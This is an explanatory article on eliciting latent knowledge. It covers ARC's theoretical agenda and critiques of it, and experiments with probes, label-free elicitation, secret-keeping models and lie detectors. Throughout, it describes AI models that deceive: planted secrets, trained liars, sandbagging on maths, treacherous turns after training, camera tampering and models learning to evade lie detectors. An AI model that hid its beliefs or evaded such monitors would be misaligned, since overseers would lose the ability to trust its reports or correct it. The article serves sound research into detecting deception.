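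The answer therefore depends on what "every case" means. It could mean that a method must work for any weights, even ones a cryptographer has scrambled, using only the weights themselves. If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out an efficient method of this kind for backdoors. Worst-case ELK is less demanding. The method only has to handle what training might produce, and the developers can record the training, since they run it themselves. The theorem doesn't rule out such a method, but that is little reason to expect one, because a record of countless small weight changes may be as hard to read as the weights.

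### Doubts from a former ARC researcher

In 2025 David Matolcsi, who had spent a year working on ARC's agenda, published a detailed critique. One of his worries is false alarms. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with nanobots, which never appeared in training. The AI builds its own nanobots to shoot down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define "the usual reason" so that it includes this rescue but excludes tampering. He suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set off the alarm. His colleagues agreed that false alarms would happen, but expected them only in stranger situations.

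ARC's proposed remedy relies on tampering plans being fragile. Removing half the steps from an honest defence may let the robber take the diamond, but the cameras will all agree that it is gone. Removing half the steps from a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but could fail if the robber also wants to rig the cameras and an honest AI protects them. Removing half of the AI's protective steps would then let the robber rig half the cameras, so their pictures would conflict and the method would mistake the honest plan for tampering. He says ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

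Matolcsi also criticises a simpler version of the problem that ARC often used, in which developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't. They want to detect when the fast model's answer differs from the slow model's without running the slow model. For chess, the slow model could be an exhaustive search through every continuation, and the fast one a strong chess program. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi can't imagine how anyone could match the program's activations to parts of an exponentially long search, and so detect when the program played badly on purpose. This is a good reason to doubt that the slow model helps. Deliberate blunders might still be detectable, because the program's own activations might reveal that it had found a better move. Matolcsi accepts that something like this is possible in principle.

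Matolcsi's objection about deceptive models is more fundamental. ARC hoped that honest answers in training and strategic lies afterwards would come from different mechanisms. But a model that always does whatever gains it the most power in the long run might behave well in training and betray its users later for the same reason. A definition of "the usual reason" narrow enough to exclude the betrayal might also exclude a lot of harmless behaviour. He admits that these disagreements are hard to settle because nobody has anything close to a working algorithm.

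### From anomalies to estimates

The June 2026 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that Matolcsi's critique predates much of ARC's current agenda. But the post's author, speaking only for himself, describes anomaly detection much as Matolcsi does. He writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, that he can't begin to explain how it would work, and that it is "mostly on the back burner".

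The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on estimating a model's behaviour from its weights. It plans to look for structure in the model during training, use that structure to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) illustrates why this might work better than testing. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then 10^−18. Measuring it by running the model on random inputs would take roughly 10^18 runs, but about three million would be enough to estimate the three conditions' probabilities separately.

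The central conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is weaker than this. One can estimate a model's average output by averaging N random runs, with an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC conjectures that a "mechanistic" estimator can always do about as well in about the same time. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it roughly means that the estimate never relies on assuming that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones.

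For example, suppose that a simple analysis of a network with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but 100 trial inputs all give 1. Someone relying on sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n, because it revises its estimate only for the inputs it has checked. It would need an explanation of why the output is always 1 to reach an estimate of 1. ARC wants this caution because a deceptive model may behave well on every input that anyone tries.

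The conjecture has two versions, one for each meaning of "every case". In the first, a short enough explanation exists for any set of weights, but nobody has to be able to find it. Scrambling a network doesn't refute this version, because the explanation could contain the key. In the second, every training procedure has a matching procedure that builds an explanation alongside the model in a similar amount of time. The explaining procedure has access to the same random choices as training, and its explanations have to be good enough on average over those choices. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the total time would double, which the Alignment Research Center considers a small burden for avoiding catastrophe.

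ARC has started with networks whose weights are random. It calls these problems average-case, but they are unrelated to average-case ELK, which concerns models that developers have actually trained. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, without running them. For wide networks, this method is more accurate than sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several other problems, again with no learned or worst-case parameters. Hilton compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, to trained networks, to be much harder. According to the June post, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying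 structure and using it to improve an estimate.

Even an excellent estimator would leave part of ELK unsolved. Something has to judge which outputs are catastrophic, and a model smarter than the judge could fool it, just as the vault's AI can fool human raters. Some triggers may also be too rare for any estimate to pick up. Matolcsi recalls Christiano's example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number that nobody can yet factorise. The inputs developers could construct in advance would almost certainly not include those factors, so the estimated risk would be minuscule. ARC had no proposed solution when Matolcsi wrote.

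### The odds at the end of 2026

When he returned to ARC, Christiano said its plan rests mainly on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explanations of neural networks are tractable to find, which he gives a less than even chance. Both would have to be right for ARC to reach its most ambitious goals, and he puts the chance of reaching them at about 10%. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. He isn't confident in the alternatives either. In November, Patel (2026) reported in *Paul Christiano* that he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting humans control superintelligence.

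On 4 December, ARC announced that a stronger version of its conjecture had failed. The expected squared error of random sampling, added up after one sample, two samples, three and so on, is proportional to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which grows without limit. ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator could always keep this total finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that this is possible for several problems, including random logical formulas. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a general form of the conjecture, and ARC verified it in the proof-checking language Lean.

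ARC had wanted to use a finite total in place of the missing definition of "mechanistic", so that AI systems could search for estimators with a purely formal property. Hilton and colleagues are now less hopeful about finding such a simple substitute. They consider the result only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle, which the counterexample does not refute. They regard the roughly one person-year spent on the stronger conjecture as a mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon become good at such formal problems. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work.

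## What experiments show about methods that usually work

Researchers who pursue average-case ELK measure how often their methods recover knowledge from real models, and expect to deal with exotic failures if any appear. Anthropic's 2025 proposal *Putting up Bumpers* similarly argues that even if alignment stays unsolved, "we can solve the problem of catching and fixing misalignment". In EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues argue that a method can help even if it is no more accurate than human graders or the model's own answers, provided it makes different mistakes.

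In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped that experiments might produce "a pragmatic approach that works for realistic large neural networks", even one that would eventually stop scaling. But ARC objects to relying on such an approach. Christiano and colleagues wrote that if adding more sensors to the vault works, that is "at best an empirical contingency".

How reliable a method has to be depends on its use. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector gives a moderate signal, which is enough when it is one auditing tool among many. The strong hope is that it supports claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. Even the strong hope is less demanding than worst-case ELK, because it concerns a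 particular model that developers can test.

### From label-free probes to quirky models

Collin Burns and colleagues started this line of experiments in 2022 with contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for truth in a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) without labels. They wrote two versions of each question, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to assign them probabilities p and q. The loss, (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)², is lowest when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. Truth fits this pattern, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that arbitrary other features can too. In their experiments, such methods found whichever feature was most prominent, such as whether a character in the prompt agreed with the answer.

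Mallen and colleagues built a test with known answers. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob", such as adding one to the first digit of a sum. The best probe, trained only on Alice's prompts, recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts when tested on Bob's. It recovered 75% when it was trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. So these models still represented the right answer when they gave the wrong one, and a simple probe could usually find it.

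### Training a model on its own labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, returned to the idea of doing without labels. Their algorithm takes a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the true/false labels that maximise

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions,

where α is a positive weight. To measure mutual predictability, the algorithm shows the model all the labels except one, asks how probable the missing label is, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the examples. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same maths problem that both carry the label "true". The search usually starts from eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

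The researchers tested this on Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the two other standard benchmarks. The comparison models learned from labels the researchers supplied. These labels were the benchmark's correct answers, except in the task about helpful replies, where they were individual human annotators' judgements.

| Task | Model's own labels | Supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
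|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

The blog task is the most relevant to ELK, because five human annotators got only about 60% of the answers right. Without human help, the algorithm extracted information that the model could detect in the text but people couldn't. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

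The algorithm failed completely when the target was an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. It finds concepts that are already prominent in the model, and truth is not the only one. "What a human would conclude" is also a coherent concept, so labels based on it could be consistent and easy to predict from one another. The formula has no term that favors true labels over labels that match human belief. The blog task doesn't show which of the two the algorithm would find in a hard case, because human guesses on that task were barely better than chance and may not have formed much of a pattern.

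In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such failures in label-free methods and methods trained on easy questions, using the same Llama models. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt to a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, but most lost less than two when the tense of a solution was changed. Nearly all the methods sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the model was asked whether the statements were true.

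Canavan and colleagues also tried training sets in which 99% or 100% of the computer commands were safe, as a developer looking for rare sabotage would realistically have. Only a probe trained on simple number comparisons picked out malicious commands well, and only on the larger model. No method was reliable on all the challenges. These results suggest that standard benchmarks overstate how well label-free methods work, but they don't directly refute Wen and colleagues' results, because Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning methods.

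### Secrets and lies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to hide something they know. The first answers as though it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The second gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The third follows instructions written in a simple code but doesn't disclose them. A smaller model acting as auditor, told what sort of secret to look for, tried to guess each one.

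When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the most effective method was a crude trick in which the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. With this trick or a similar one, the auditor correctly guessed the gender or the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. The secret word was much harder to get. In the gender and instruction settings, tools that read the model's activations also beat a baseline auditor that saw only the question and reply, but by a smaller margin, partly because a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret in its activations.

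The secrets came from a single round of fine-tuning, and Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets that develop more naturally could be harder to extract. The trick also probably wouldn't help with ELK's central problem, the human simulator, because it works by getting around a habit of refusing, which a human simulator doesn't have.

The Security Institute's study tested whether detectors can recognise lies, which it defines as false statements that the model believes to be false. A model trained to call the sky green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe the claim or may be repeating it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Their summary post, *Did you lie*, adds that Llama 3.3 70B, a common starting point for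 such models, falsely confesses to hidden goals and similar faults on 17–27% of questions.

They therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on the 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6. Each one reasons openly about its hidden behaviour in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, and then denies the behaviour in its answer. One kind, for example, deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels honest. Random guessing would score 0.50.

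| Detector | What it uses | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" to 50 irrelevant questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 when a prompt made a model hide what it knew about the user's gender, so training a model to hide this seems to have weakened the probe. The other two detectors did badly on this behaviour whether it was prompted or trained. A separate judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the models' reasoning and scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach and the weak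 hope is still plausible.

Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors got better at catching lies the models were prompted to tell as the models became more capable. This result favours the optimists, but it is unknown whether it holds for lies that models were trained to tell.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, found a similar split between familiar and unfamiliar lies. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had just lied. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but only to 0.70–0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98–0.99 with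 only a simple prompt. Probes can do even worse on new data. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, reports that each of the five probes tested rated lies as more honest than the truth on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

Developers can also train models directly for honesty. Anthropic researchers tried this in November 2025 on models that state things they believe to be false. According to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, general honesty training raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%, leaving about a third dishonest, and models asked to classify their own statements detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82–0.88. Developers cannot count on more capable models being more honest, because *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models have more accurate beliefs but are no more honest under pressure.

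### Did anyone test a hard case?

In November 2022 the Alignment Research Center wrote that existing models "don't pose hard instances of ELK". It thought even the toy vaults it proposed for experiments would be fairly easy. In one, a robot on a grid pushes rocks around to stop a robber from reaching a diamond. The Center saw little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator in such a simple world, so it thought ordinary training on labelled examples should work.

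A hard instance requires a model that knows something people can't confirm, and training that leaves it free to report what people would believe instead. Models now outperform experts at many tasks, but that alone isn't enough, because people can still check some of the results, such as a proof that mathematicians had failed to find. As models improve, the first condition will hold more often, and the second already holds wherever human approval determines the reward. ARC's statement is therefore no longer a safe assumption about the best models, but none of these experiments has produced a clear hard instance.

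None of these experiments tested knowledge that the evaluators lacked. Cywiński and colleagues planted the secrets they looked for, and Hopkins and colleagues compared each suspected lie with the model's answer to a neutral question. Wen and colleagues came closest with the blog posts, but the dataset included each author's self-reported gender, so they could check the answers.

Mallen and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid because there is no ground truth to score a method against where experts struggle. The usual workaround is "sandwiching", in which people who know less than the model supply the training signal and experts who know more than the model score the result. This would expose a reporter that imitates the less informed group, but a reporter that imitates the experts would pass, because it would fail only on questions where the experts are also wrong.

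Lying is harder to test for because evaluators also have to know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In Hopkins and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the labels changed when another model reviewed them. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test models whose lies are detectable somehow, which excludes the most worrying liars.

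Newer methods face the same gap. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good that oversight is, and then asking at deployment for the answer an "ideal" evaluator would approve. This would elicit what the model knows if it extrapolates from weak graders to better ones and on to the truth. But it might instead learn to simulate the best-informed graders, and the available tests wouldn't show the difference.

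Canavan and colleagues warn that a method used to catch AI behaviour humans wouldn't notice could fail silently until the failure was catastrophic. Experiments can still rule methods out, because a method that loses most of its accuracy when researchers change the kind of lie is unlikely to cope with a superhuman model. Passing these tests is a much weaker reason to trust a method.

### Choosing among a thousand plans

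A success rate that sounds high may be too low once an AI searches through many plans. Suppose 1,010 plans lead to footage of a safe diamond, but only ten protect it and the other 1,000 tamper with the cameras. A reporter that approves every good plan and catches 99% of the tampering still approves ten bad plans. The system can't tell these from the ten good ones, so a random choice among the approved plans loses the diamond half the time. The table varies these invented numbers, with ten good plans in every row.

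| Tampering plans | Share the reporter catches | Bad plans left | Chance of choosing a bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 on average | about 2% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 100 | 91% |

With 1,000 tampering plans, the reporter would have to catch about 99.99% of them to bring the risk down to 1%. No detector in these studies comes near that on unfamiliar lies. The calculation may understate the risk, because it assumes a random choice among the approved plans, while a real search may favor plans the reporter wrongly approves.

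One reply from empiricists is to limit the search to plans that resemble ones people already understand, because tampering may be much rarer among them. Drawing fewer plans at random wouldn't help, since the proportion of bad ones would stay the same. If only 20 tampering plans remained, the same 99% reporter would cut the risk to about 2%. The system might miss good but unusual plans, but ARC thought in 2022 that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still achieve superhuman results in many cases.

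They can also combine checks. If a second check caught 90% of the ten bad plans that got past the reporter, one bad plan would remain alongside the ten good ones. This works only if the checks make different mistakes, because a trick that gets past both would leave all ten bad plans in place. Canavan and colleagues found that combining several probes, or combining label-free training with easy labelled questions, only partly solved the probes' problems. Combining different kinds of checks may work better. EleutherAI found that a model acting as judge could use the context of a conversation in ways that probes couldn't.

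The best reply is that sensible developers wouldn't choose any of the 20 remaining plans. The reporter rejected 990 of the 1,010 plans, which is overwhelming evidence that the system tends to propose tampering, so the developers should stop and fix the system. A detector that misses some tampering can still reveal this tendency, as long as the system shows it often enough and before a single bad plan can do irreparable harm.

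Fixing the system is also risky, because training a model against a detector may teach it to evade the detector. The research group FAR.AI tested this in *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) by training language models with a lie detector. Some became honest and others learned to lie undetected. The result depended heavily on how strongly training penalised a model for departing from its original, honest version. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, strengthening this penalty cut the rate of deception from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. Developers could also keep one detector out of training, so that a model that had learned to fool the others might still trigger it.
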